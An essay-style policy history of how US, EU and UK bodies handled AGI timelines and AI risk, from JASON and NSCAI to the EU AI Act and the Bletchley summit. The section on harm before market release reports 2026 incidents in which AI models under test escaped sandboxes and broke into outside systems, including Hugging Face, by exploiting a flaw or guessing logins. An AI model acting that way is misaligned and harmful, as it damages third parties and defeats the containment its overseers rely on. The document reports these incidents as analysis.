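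JASON had written only that it saw no present signs of a revolution in AGI, but readers outside the Pentagon took the message further. In its summary that January, the Federation of American Scientists put sentient machines "far over the horizon" and suggested that they might always remain fictional. Motherboard's headline, *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*, presented a judgement about current research as an assurance about the future.

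### Why Allen and Chan took general AI more seriously

In August, The Washington Times (2017) gave its readers the opposite message. Its article on Allen and Chan's study listed robot assassins, very fast cyberattack machines, driverless car bombs and swarms of small explosive drones among the weapons to come. It also quoted their view that, on "speculative but plausible hypotheses", general AI, and especially superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person), posed "a potentially existential threat to humanity".

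Allen and Chan thought that AI could change national security as much as nuclear weapons, aircraft and computers had. Their eleven recommendations served three aims: preserving America's technical lead, supporting peaceful and commercial uses, and managing catastrophic risk. Four recommendations concerned catastrophic risk:

- The National Security Council, the Pentagon and the State Department should study which uses of AI the United States should try to restrict by treaty.
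- The Pentagon and the intelligence services should set up organisations dedicated to AI safety.
- The Pentagon's research agency DARPA should fund work on fail-safe mechanisms.
- Government technical agencies should look for ways to counter forgeries made with AI.

None of these measures was specific to superintelligence. A fail-safe is useful in a drone that misidentifies a target, and forged recordings were a problem for the next few years. But safety organisations and treaties take a long time to set up, so an early start makes most sense to someone who thinks much more dangerous systems may come. Allen and Chan also wanted the Pentagon to pay for long-term studies of where AI was heading. The existential threat strengthened the case for measures that nearer dangers already justified, and Allen and Chan did not have to choose a date for AGI.

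The two studies differ partly because they had different purposes. JASON reviewed unclassified basic research, heard mainly from academics, and answered questions about whether certain breakthroughs had happened. In 2016, they had not. Allen and Chan asked how AI might affect military, economic and intelligence power, and looked for lessons in the history of nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biological technology. Governments had sometimes had to manage those technologies before anyone knew how dangerous they would become. Someone with that history in mind is likely to treat a plausible catastrophe as a reason to prepare, whereas a reviewer of current research will look for signs that it is coming.

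The two studies are compatible on the facts, since AGI research could be making little visible progress in 2017 and still lead to great danger later. In practice, they differed on what an official should do in the meantime. JASON's readers could reasonably conclude that the Pentagon needed better engineering and a small AGI research budget. Allen and Chan's readers had reason to add a safety staff and a list of possible treaties. If AGI proved to be a century away, the extra cost would be small, and the new staff could work on ordinary accidents.

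### The commission's ranking of threats

Eric Schmidt, formerly chief executive of Google, chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). Members of Congress and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose the commissioners to advise on AI and national security. According to The Washington Times (2021), the commissioners wrote in their final report that "we must win the AI competition" with China, and wanted the federal government to spend billions of dollars. VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report* reported that they gave China more space than any other foreign country and concluded that the United States could lose its military technical superiority within a decade.

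NSCAI's *Chair and Vice Chair Letter* said that hostile states were already using AI to spread disinformation. It predicted that states, criminals and terrorists would mount AI-powered cyberattacks and turn commercial drones into "smart weapons". The January draft gave recent examples. Hackers already had AI-enabled tools, anyone could download software for making fake videos, and Azerbaijan had used Turkish drones and Israeli loitering munitions against Armenia in the autumn of 2020.

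NSCAI considered the government's slow adoption of AI a danger in itself. The commissioners expected AI to cut the time for some decisions from minutes to seconds, and argued that people could not defend against attacks at that speed without machines of their own. They called facing AI-equipped enemies without using AI "an invitation to disaster". They also warned that hasty adoption could cause escalation or lose the public's trust, and advised the government to "be quick, but don't hurry". They therefore recommended using more AI to counter one set of AI risks, and testing it to contain the risks it would add.

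Eight of the draft's sixteen chapters concern defence and intelligence, including one on autonomous weapons and the risks of AI-enabled warfare and another on privacy and civil rights. The other eight concern technological competition, from recruiting talent to making microchips. No chapter deals with general AI, which gets one paragraph in an introductory survey of the technology.

This distribution fits the dates in the draft. China had set 2030 as its target for leading the world in AI, and the commissioners thought it could overtake the United States within ten years. They also believed many of the most important effects would come from finding uses for existing algorithms, some more than a decade old. Anyone who accepts these estimates will put recruitment, chips and procurement ahead of general AI. The ranking also reflected the commission's national security task, China's published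 plan, and the cyberattacks and disinformation already under way.

### "Decades away" in a chapter about surprises

In the January draft's paragraph on general AI, the commissioners first listed what people could do that machines could not, such as applying a skill learned in one task to another and reasoning with common sense. They then wrote that more general AI would have "an enormous impact economically, socially, and in terms of security". They added that breakthroughs were "decades away and in no way guaranteed", but that the country should still study such systems and work to create them.

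The commissioners did not mention that general AI might be dangerous or hard to control. They presented it as a goal worth pursuing but distant, so how to pursue it safely was not an urgent question. Enthusiasm for general AI continued after expected timelines shortened, and in 2024 a different body, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, called for a crash programme to build it.

Two pages before its forecast, NSCAI admitted that forecasting AI was difficult. It wrote that five years earlier "few would have predicted" systems that could produce text almost indistinguishable from human prose. The commissioners repeated this admission in March in *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, a chapter of the final report, and again described AI as having shown only "narrow and deep competencies" so far.

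The admission should have made the commissioners less sure of "decades". If experts had failed to foresee the most striking advance of the previous five years, their estimates for the next thirty needed a wide range. The draft gave no range, probability or source for the date, and it listed no signs that would justify a new estimate. In these respects it was less careful than the 2016 White House report.

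The commissioners' source for the admission, the GPT-3 paper *Language Models Are Few-Shot Learners*, was also evidence about general AI. Its main result was that a single model could attempt many different tasks after seeing a few examples of each in its instructions, without further training. The commissioners noted that new language systems could answer questions, write meaningful prose and produce computer code from a description. Yet they continued to list an inability to generalise to related problems among the limits of machine learning. They were right not to announce that AGI had arrived, because GPT-3 was unreliable and far from AGI. But it was a clear example of one method taking over work that had needed several, which the White House council had named as a warning sign.

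The forecast that breakthroughs were decades away also covered only one of the two routes to general AI in a debate the commissioners described. Some people thought general AI required specific breakthroughs, while others thought researchers would gradually widen the abilities of existing systems. If the second group was right, AI could become general without any single breakthrough, and officials waiting for one would get no signal.

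NSCAI also assumed that there would be time to react. The commissioners wrote in their introduction that "The AI revolution is not a strategic surprise", because people could follow the research and anticipate its uses before the full consequences for security arrived. That was reasonable for drones and face recognition, which had been spreading for years, but much less safe for language models, since on the commissioners' own account hardly anyone had foreseen the recent advances.

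### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

While its advisers debated AGI, the Pentagon already had a binding policy, issued in November 2012, on machines that could kill without a further human decision. It replaced that policy in January 2023 with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023). The directive's stated purpose is to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. Edwards (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapon Systems Directive*, describes the worry as "unintended engagements", in which a weapon attacks something its operators did not mean to attack. This is close to JASON's concern about unpredictable mistakes, although the first version of the directive came four years before the JASON study.

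The Pentagon defined an autonomous weapon by what it does, regardless of how intelligent it is. The definition, quoted in the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, covers any weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A simple device that finds and homes in on radar signals by itself could qualify, while a far more capable system that only advises a commander would not. Because the definition contains no forecast, progress in AI cannot make it out of date the way it did the forecast of "decades away". The drawback is that officials can apply the definition without asking how capable AI is becoming, or how much an advisory system influences the person who gives the order.

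The revision changed the procedure much more than the policy. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) reviews the new directive. Scharre led the drafting of the old one, and his think tank called the revision the first major update since 2012. According to Breaking Defense (2023), the directive grew from 15 pages to 24, adding ethical principles, a flowchart for officials deciding whether a weapon may proceed, and a working group to oversee reviews. It contained no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. The clearer procedure may still have mattered, because the old one had seen little use. Human Rights Watch (2023), which considered the new directive inadequate, cited a 2019 finding that no weapon was known to have gone through the required review by senior officials.

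Officials cited progress in AI as a reason for the update. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defence, spoke of "dramatic advances in technology", and Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive* (2023) also lists changes in the department's structure and in the security environment. The first version appeared in the year when a deep-learning system first won the main image-recognition contest, and the second about two months after the release of ChatGPT. Yet the Pentagon kept almost the same definition and described the same danger, a weapon that malfunctions or misjudges its target.

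The Pentagon also left cyber weapons outside the directive, as it had in 2012. Michael Horowitz, who directed its office for emerging capabilities policy, told reporters that other policies already governed these weapons and that the department saw no need to add a cyber requirement (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon system*, 2023). Two years earlier, NSCAI had named AI-powered cyberattack as one of the main threats to the country and argued that people could not keep up with it unaided. Defenders who took that advice would hand more decisions to software in a field that the Pentagon's main rules on autonomous weapons did not cover.

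## The European Union's AI Act, from uses to general-purpose models

In April 2021 the European Commission, the European Union's executive body, proposed an AI Act that would regulate each system according to the use its maker intended. Like the Pentagon's definition of autonomous weapons, this approach contained no explicit forecast, but it depended on a timeline assumption because it could work only while AI systems had particular uses. Ten months earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-3, which wasn't designed for any particular use. Lawmakers spent much of the three years after the proposal working out how to fit such models into the law.

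### How the Commission sorted AI by use

The Commission divided AI into four levels of risk. It proposed to ban a few practices, including social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, live biometric identification by police in public places, for example by matching faces in a crowd against a database. Makers of high-risk systems would have to meet standards for data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. Makers of chatbots would only have to ensure that users knew they were dealing with a machine. The Commission proposed no rules for everything else, including spam filters and video games. This last group included the vast majority of AI systems, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission proposes first ever legal framework to regulate AI*.

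A system's risk level depended largely on its "intended purpose", the use its provider specified in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider is the company or public body that develops a system and puts it on the market. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) explains that the Commission took the idea from product safety law. A manufacturer of medical devices, for example, states what a device is for, then tests and sells it for that use. *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, notes that such law presupposes a product with "a single, well-defined purpose". A model that can summarise a contract, write a computer virus and discuss a patient's symptoms has no such purpose.

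There were good reasons to regulate uses. The same face-matching software that harmlessly unlocks a phone is dangerous when police use it to pick a suspect out of a crowd. The European Commission also wanted to burden companies as little as possible. Its *Explanatory Memorandum* to the proposal limited the law to situations that already justified concern or where concern could "reasonably be anticipated in the near future". The memorandum gave no date for "the near future", but the Act was eventually due to apply in full in August 2026, so officials needed to anticipate at least five years of progress just to cover the time before all the rules took effect.

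Boine and Rolnick suggest that the Commission pictured AI so narrowly because public debate was turning, by 2018, to software that scores people. ProPublica had reported on the risk score used by American judges in 2016, and in 2018 newspapers exposed Cambridge Analytica, a firm that had inferred voters' personalities from their Facebook likes. Both products relied on long-established statistics, and neither company called its product AI, but policymakers increasingly did. In a policy paper of February 2020, the Commission proposed to judge risk by sector and intended use, and it kept this approach after GPT-3 came out four months later. Its definition of AI also changed. In April 2018 it had defined AI as systems that take actions "with some degree of autonomy" to achieve goals, while its 2021 definition described software that generates outputs such as predictions and recommendations, and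 no longer mentioned autonomy.

### The harms the design covered, and those it left out

The Commission listed eight areas in which AI could be high-risk: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to public and private services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy. Most of the harms happen to an identifiable person, as when hiring software rejects a qualified applicant, a bank's software refuses a loan, or a police camera identifies the wrong person. There was plenty of evidence for such harms. *Byte by byte*, an investigation by the anti-lobbying group Corporate Europe Observatory, cites faulty algorithms in the Netherlands, Britain and Australia that led to false accusations of benefit fraud against thousands of people. That evidence could explain much of the list without any view about timelines, as in the 2016 White House report.

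Some harms did not fit the list. In *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation* (August 2021), Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues gave the example of a digital assistant that advises people on money, law or health. Bad advice could do serious damage, but the assistant did not appear to belong to any of the eight areas. Other harms affect society without clearly injuring any one person. For example, AI-generated falsehoods might erode trust in science, or a popular assistant might steer millions of users towards one ideology.

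The Commission planned to update the list, but officials could add a new use only if it fell within one of the eight areas and was at least as dangerous to health, safety or fundamental rights as the uses already there. They could therefore respond quickly to a new kind of hiring software, but not to a kind of harm the drafters had missed. Clarke and colleagues asked that officials also be able to add new areas and societal harms. They argued that AI was too general and was advancing too fast for anyone to foresee its effects.

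The design also did not address loss of control. Thomas Metzinger, an ethics professor on the Commission's expert group on AI, had proposed red lines for AGI and for AI that "people can no longer understand and control". According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the group did not take him seriously. Less than five years later, negotiators were discussing special rules for models whose abilities "may not yet be fully understood".

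### How lawmakers revised the text

The Council of the EU and the elected European Parliament both had to agree on the Commission's proposal before it could become law. In the Council, ministers from the member states negotiate under a presidency that passes to another country every six months.

| Date | Text | Duties for makers of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal | No separate duties |
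| November 2021 | Slovenian presidency's draft | An explicit exemption |
| December 2022 | Council's position | Some of the high-risk requirements, with details to follow |
| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Risk reduction, testing, documentation and registration |
| December 2023 | Final agreement | Basic duties for all models and more for the most capable |

Critics pointed out the gap during the Commission's public consultation in August 2021, 15 months before the release of ChatGPT. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with dangers from advanced technology, published its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021) on 4 August. According to a summary, *Literature note on Future of Life*, FLI asked lawmakers to take account of future risks and described how GPT-3 often linked Muslims with violence. Six days later, Clarke and colleagues published their response,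 which named GPT-3 and MuZero, a game-playing system from the company DeepMind, as early examples of increasingly general AI. If a company adapted a general language model for courts or hospitals, it was unclear whether that company or the model's maker had to meet the requirements. Clarke and colleagues wanted the Commission to settle this "now, before these systems become more dominant in the market".

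Slovenia's government, which then held the Council presidency, settled the question of who should be responsible under the Act in favour of the model makers. Its draft of 29 November, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), said that general-purpose systems had no intended purpose, so selling one should "not, as such, trigger any of the requirements". Anyone who sold such a system for a particular purpose, or built it into a regulated product, would count as the provider and bear the duties. The original maker was to cooperate "as appropriate".

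The draft's examples of general-purpose functions included speech recognition, translation, pattern detection and question answering. It seems to treat these as components that other companies would build into finished products. Holding the builder of the finished product responsible makes sense for such components, but it works less well if the main danger lies in the component itself. A small firm that rents access to a large model cannot retrain it, and may not know what else the model can do.

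In 2022 FLI made that case repeatedly. In a May position paper, it warned that general-purpose systems could spread into new areas "much faster than the EU can adopt new acts" (quoted in Open Future's *Future of Life Institute's paper on GPAI*, 2022). In June, Shrishak and Uuk complained in *The EU AI law will not be future-proof* (2022) that the Council's first partial draft still did not address the harms from these systems. France, which held the Council presidency for the first half of the year, proposed to treat them separately from other AI. On 25 October, five weeks before ChatGPT appeared, FLI published a letter in which ten civil society groups argued that the few companies making general-purpose AI had huge resources and should share responsibility with the businesses that used it (Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI*, 2022).

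The Council adopted its position in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release. Member states cautiously reversed the 2021 exemption. They agreed that some requirements for high-risk systems should also apply to general-purpose ones, but left the Commission to decide later how they would apply.

Parliament went further after ChatGPT became popular. In March 2023 its two lead negotiators proposed a high-risk classification for systems that wrote complex text without human oversight. Axel Voss, a conservative member, objected that this would cover many activities "that are not risky at all". By June, Parliament had settled on separate duties for foundation models, its term for models trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. According to *MEPs' EU AI Act proposals focus on 'foundation models'*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, makers would have to register their models and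 show that they had identified and reduced foreseeable risks to health, safety, rights, the environment and democracy. Makers of models that generate text or images would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

The plan to set stricter requirements for the most capable models took shape during 2023. Bruegel argued that strict requirements for every foundation model would protect the market leaders from smaller rivals, and proposed applying the full requirements only to "systemic" models. Regulators could identify these partly by the computing power and money used to develop them, both known before release. By October, negotiators were considering a top tier for "very capable" models, which would have covered about ten companies and included regular outside checks.

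### Did ChatGPT catch lawmakers out?

Many writers say that ChatGPT caught EU legislators unprepared. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, write that its popularity "surprised" them. Boine and Rolnick state that policymakers realised after its release that the Act had a significant gap, and compare the late additions to fitting a square peg into a round hole. Uuk (July 2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, calls this story good but incomplete. According to Uuk, critics had identified the gap in 2021, and governments were already working on it when ChatGPT made the problem "politically impossible to ignore".

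The dated documents support Uuk's claim that lawmakers knew about general-purpose AI, since member states could hardly have discussed exempting it in November 2021 otherwise. But Uuk is too generous to the drafters, who noticed the gap and decided to leave it open. He describes the Slovenian draft as suggesting that such systems might need separate treatment, and doesn't mention that it would have exempted their makers from every requirement.

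ChatGPT seems to have changed lawmakers' view of how much general-purpose models mattered and how soon. It can't explain the Council's move towards some duties for these models by late 2022, which followed more than a year of negotiation. But the demanding rules for the most capable models came only in 2023, after ChatGPT had gained an estimated 100 million monthly users in two months. Without ChatGPT, the Act would probably still have contained duties for general-purpose AI, but weaker ones.

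Uuk has an interest in presenting the revision as a success. He heads European policy and research at FLI, which lobbied for the rules he defends, and his biography credits him with helping to shape them. He co-wrote the June 2022 article criticising the Council's draft and a paper for the final negotiations (Brakel and Uuk (2023), in *FLI Position Paper*), which cited AI pioneers' warnings about advanced systems as a reason for a strong Act. In those negotiations, FLI recommended that the definition of general-purpose AI include foundation models and generative systems, and the final text has a single general-purpose category. Uuk's interest doesn't weaken the evidence of warnings published years earlier.

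### The lobbying on the other side

Companies that made large models lobbied for rules on uses. Shortly before releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI told the EU that the law should focus on applications, and Microsoft told the Commission the same in March 2023. Under such a law, most duties would fall on their customers. Members of Parliament registered 277 meetings about AI in 2023 up to mid-October, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Of these, 185 were with industry and trade associations, and about one in ten were with civil society. The busiest month was March, with 67 meetings, when the lead negotiators proposed the high-risk label for ChatGPT. Senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI that year, 84 of them with industry.

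In position papers, Google asked for rules to cover only the most capable models, and only when customers put them to high-risk uses. Microsoft asked negotiators to remove references to independent experts and to exempt foundation models "not placed on the market". Both companies opposed a duty to disclose copyrighted training material.

European governments with their own AI companies to protect joined in. France had high hopes for Mistral AI, a start-up founded in 2023 whose major investors included Eric Schmidt, the former chair of the American NSCAI. In the autumn, France, Germany and Italy reportedly opposed any regulation of foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting. The three governments may still have expected rapid progress. Robert Habeck, Germany's economy minister, said Europe's future competitiveness depended on developing AI there. Someone who expects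 AI to become powerful soon can conclude that Europe needs strict rules, or that its own companies need to catch up first.

Another argument for regulating uses did not depend on a company's interests. Luke Scanlon, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, pointed out that anyone could already obtain more than 150,000 open-source models. He thought regulators could not certify each one as a product and should manage risks and outcomes instead. His argument is strongest for the many small models that few people use and weaker for the few very large ones, because only a few companies can afford to train those and a regulator can easily find them.

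Before the final agreement, Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the largest technology companies had mostly succeeded in keeping out requirements for foundation models. The deal that the institutions reached in December 2023 was more mixed. It included binding duties for model makers and a public summary of training content, and it followed a negotiating session that Gstrein and colleagues put at 36 hours. Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*.

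### What the final law requires

The law kept the Commission's categories of use and added rules for general-purpose models. Every provider of such a model must:

- keep technical documentation
- give businesses that build on the model the information they need
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence have only the last two duties, unless the model poses a systemic risk. A systemic risk is one large enough to affect society as a whole, such as the risk that a model helps people carry out major cyberattacks or make chemical or biological weapons. Providers of models with systemic risk, open or not, must also evaluate them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, protect them against theft and attack, and report serious incidents.

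The Commission presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. That is about 30 times the computation used for GPT-3, and a tenth of the threshold in a 2023 American executive order. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add models below the threshold. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, calls this method imperfect but the best available. A company can estimate the computation before training begins, but it can't measure a model's capabilities until the model exists.

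A fixed threshold becomes less accurate over time. As computing power gets cheaper, more models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, and regulators will have to deal with many that are no longer near the frontier. Better training methods will also let developers build dangerous models with less computation, so some will fall below the threshold.

### The tools for keeping the law up to date

The lawmakers expected such changes and gave the Commission several ways to respond. It can amend the 10²⁵ threshold or add other measures of capability without member states and Parliament having to renegotiate the law. It does this through a delegated act, which it drafts itself and which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects.

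A voluntary Code of Practice sets out more detailed expectations, which providers can follow to show that they comply. The AI Office, a new body within the Commission, organised the drafting, and nearly a thousand organisations and individuals took part. The office published the Code on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began to apply. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A code is easier to revise than a law, but companies can decline to sign revisions they dislike.

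A scientific panel of 60 experts, none of whom may have ties to AI providers, can alert the AI Office to a model that the panel believes poses a systemic risk. The office can then demand documents, test the model and decide that the stricter duties apply to it, whereas the American plan of 2016 to watch for milestones did not provide for a response.

The law also sets dates for review, as Clarke and colleagues had asked in 2021. As enacted, it requires the Commission to consider changes to the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices every year, and to evaluate the whole law by August 2029 and every four years thereafter. Four years is a long interval in this field, where less than three years passed between ChatGPT's release and the start of the duties for general-purpose models. The Commission still cannot add a new high-risk area by itself, so addressing a harm outside the eight areas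 requires new legislation.

Even with these tools, the safeguard took a long time to take effect. The duties for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, almost exactly five years after FLI's first warning. Since then it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Centre for Future Generations had warned that the requirements for the largest models might be out of date before they took effect. By July 2026 the AI Office employed more than 125 people, close to the roughly 140 the Commission had planned in 2024, before it knew what the first cases would involve.

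### Harm before a model reaches the market

Most of the AI Act's duties begin when a system or general-purpose model is "placed on the market", which means first made available in the EU (European Union, 2024). This approach also comes from product safety. A faulty toaster endangers few people while it is still in the factory, and hiring software cannot reject anyone until an employer uses it. The Slovenian draft of 2021 explicitly excluded research and development that did not lead to a sale, and the final law excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The lawmakers replaced the assumption that every system has one purpose, but they largely kept the assumption that risk begins with release. As an exception, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the 10²⁵ threshold, which can be before training ends.

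In the summer of 2026, AI agents caused harm during testing, and none of that harm depended on a customer using the model. In July, OpenAI was evaluating its models' hacking skills when they escaped from test environments meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, through a previously unknown software flaw (Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test by guessing login details, which it treated as allowed under the test (Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

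In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the AI Office had sent requests for information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The office sent them to OpenAI and Anthropic after it judged the companies' voluntary documents inadequate, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the case as the first test of the Commission's new powers. Virkkunen said AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". A few years earlier, Metzinger had tried to interest the Commission's experts in much the same principle, without success.

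Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. If the companies were testing unreleased models, the exclusion for research and testing may protect them. The exclusion would be harder to apply to a model already on sale in the EU, because it covers only the period before release. It also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face's servers were real-world systems. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. An agent that breaks out of a simulation by itself does not fit that definition well, and a general-purpose model has no single intended purpose to test. The Act's old product-safety vocabulary caused the same difficulty in 2021.

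On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month, though the decision might slip to January. Two days later the Commission was still assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). If the exclusion does cover the tests, the AI Office will have little power over a dangerous model until its maker releases it. The Commission can change the compute threshold by itself, but narrowing the exclusion would require Parliament and the member states to amend the law.

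## The United Kingdom and the International AI Safety Report

In September 2021, five months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act, the British government published a ten-year plan for AI that discussed AGI by name. In March 2023, the government described the existential risk from AGI as improbable. That November, it hosted an international summit on the dangers of the most advanced AI. It published a text at each step, so readers can see when its wording changed and what happened in between.

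### The 2021 strategy

The UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) is unusual in listing the government's assumptions about the coming decade: that progress in AI would depend on access to people, data, computing power and finance, that AI would become mainstream in much of the economy, and that regulation would have to keep pace. The list includes no assumption about how capable AI would become.

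The ministers declined to predict AGI because earlier predictions had such a poor record. They wrote that since the 1950s, periods of hype had given way to "AI winters" while the promised results remained "about 20 years away". They still concluded that the government had to watch the technology and "take seriously the possibility of AGI". This was sound reasoning, since a run of failed forecasts shows that nobody knows the date, which could still be near. In the same year, the American NSCAI had called breakthroughs "decades away" without giving a source.

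The ministers' "first focus" was still on the economic and social effects of existing AI, and they named deepfakes, targeted misinformation and attacks on critical infrastructure as dangers "here and now". The timetable reflected this order. Officials were to set up teams within six months to look ahead for AI safety problems. Work on catastrophic risks, listed under "next 12 months and beyond", consisted of finding out what the public sector could usefully do. The government also promised to monitor AI progress more precisely, but like the White House in 2016, it didn't say what finding would require a response.

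### The white paper of March 2023

The strategy had promised a white paper on regulation by early 2022, but the UK Government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) appeared on 29 March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. It proposed five principles, covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and redress, for existing regulators to apply in their own fields. Ministers planned no new regulator and, at first, no new law. They wanted to regulate "the use of AI rather than the technology itself", much as the European Commission had in 2021.

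To show what could go wrong, they described six imaginary cases:

- somebody makes a pornographic deepfake of a real person
- a chatbot recommends a dangerous activity that it found online
- a lender's software offers worse terms because of race or gender
- household devices record a family's conversations
- AI-generated disinformation undermines trust in democracy
- a hacker with little skill uses a language model to run a phishing campaign.

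AI systems in 2023 could already do, or nearly do, all of these things. The government mentioned AGI much later in the document, in a box about a proposed central team for assessing risks. It gave existential risks from AGI and biosecurity risks from AI as examples of the "high impact but low probability" risks the team would monitor. In 2021 the government had given no probability for AGI. Now it called the danger improbable but didn't say over what period or on whose estimate.

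The ministers wrote that large language models had developed "beyond expectations" over the previous four years, and that no single regulator was likely to cover them. They still thought it "premature to take specific regulatory action" on foundation models, because early rules might stifle innovation. Officials would monitor the models for the time being. The ministers suggested that developers might have to report models above a certain size, because computing power is easier to measure than data or talent. The plan relied on the unstated timeline assumption that monitoring would reveal a serious danger early enough for Parliament to legislate and regulators to hire the necessary experts.

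### From the white paper to the summit

On 24 April the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. The UK Government's press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, was mainly about growth. The taskforce would give Britain "sovereign" capabilities, pay for infrastructure and public-service purchasing, and start pilot projects within six months. The government cited research suggesting that wide use of foundation models could triple national productivity growth. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, called safety and reliability the greatest capability Britain could develop, but her reason was that the public and businesses would then trust the systems enough to use them.

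A month later Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to their joint statement, the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Silicon UK's *Downing Street Acknowledges 'Existential' Risk Of AI* called this the prime minister's first public acknowledgement of such a threat. His government's white paper had already named the threat, but as something for a future team to monitor.

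The Daily Mail's *Sunak and Google plot way to keep an eye on AI* (2023) reported on 27 May that Sunak thought the white paper, published less than two months earlier, was already out of date. In June he announced the summit and appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce. In the UK Government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, Sunak said that "we owe it to our children and our grandchildren" to ensure AI develops safely. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reported that by October he was pressing other governments to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". He largely succeeded when the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic,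 harm".

Several groups had pushed Sunak in this direction. Verdict linked his "hasty reversal" to G7 talks and to a statement, signed by Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's Sam Altman, that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The statement can't have started the change, because it came out on 30 May, six days after Sunak met the companies, but it added to the pressure. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) described policymakers as "in a state of panic" when he announced the summit. The Daily Mail reported that Sunak's own MPs wanted an annual summit to put Britain at the forefront of policing AI, a reason to hold one that didn't depend on any AI timeline. In its *Written evidence submitted to DSIT*, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank, also pointed to growing concern since March about risks to society as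 a whole.

No comparable technical advance explains the timing. GPT-4, the most capable public model at the time of the summit, was already available when ministers published the white paper. In the seven months between the two, officials mainly gained a better understanding of existing systems from companies, scientists and their own consultations. Hayward (2023), in *Is the government's approach to AI hardening?*, had already asked in June whether the tougher briefings amounted to a tougher approach. The law didn't change, and in February 2024 the government still proposed no immediate legislation on advanced models, although it accepted that binding rules would eventually be necessary.

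Critics thought the new focus took attention away from people whom AI was already harming. Just before the summit, more than 100 organisations and campaigners, including trade unions and rights groups, wrote to Sunak that it concentrated on remote existential risks and shut out the workers and communities most affected by AI. They wanted attention to algorithms that fire people, profile them for the police or affect their access to credit. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* argues more broadly that existential concerns "often eclipsed the long list of material harms" from corporate control of AI and distracted from enforcing existing laws. The institute cites a Politico article by Laurie Clarke whose headline said that "Silicon Valley Doomers" were shaping Sunak's plans.

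These critics were right about the summit's agenda, but it is harder to show that the summit reduced work on present harms, because the white paper had proposed no new law on those harms either.

### What officials wrote for Bletchley

The UK government published its evidence on 26 October, a week before the summit. Its press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, said that the work drew partly on intelligence assessments. The main document, *Frontier AI*, was a discussion paper and did not represent official policy. Officials defined "frontier AI" as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. This definition doesn't depend on a forecast because it moves with the technology. It leaves out powerful narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, although the officials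 noted that general models could make biological design tools easier to use.

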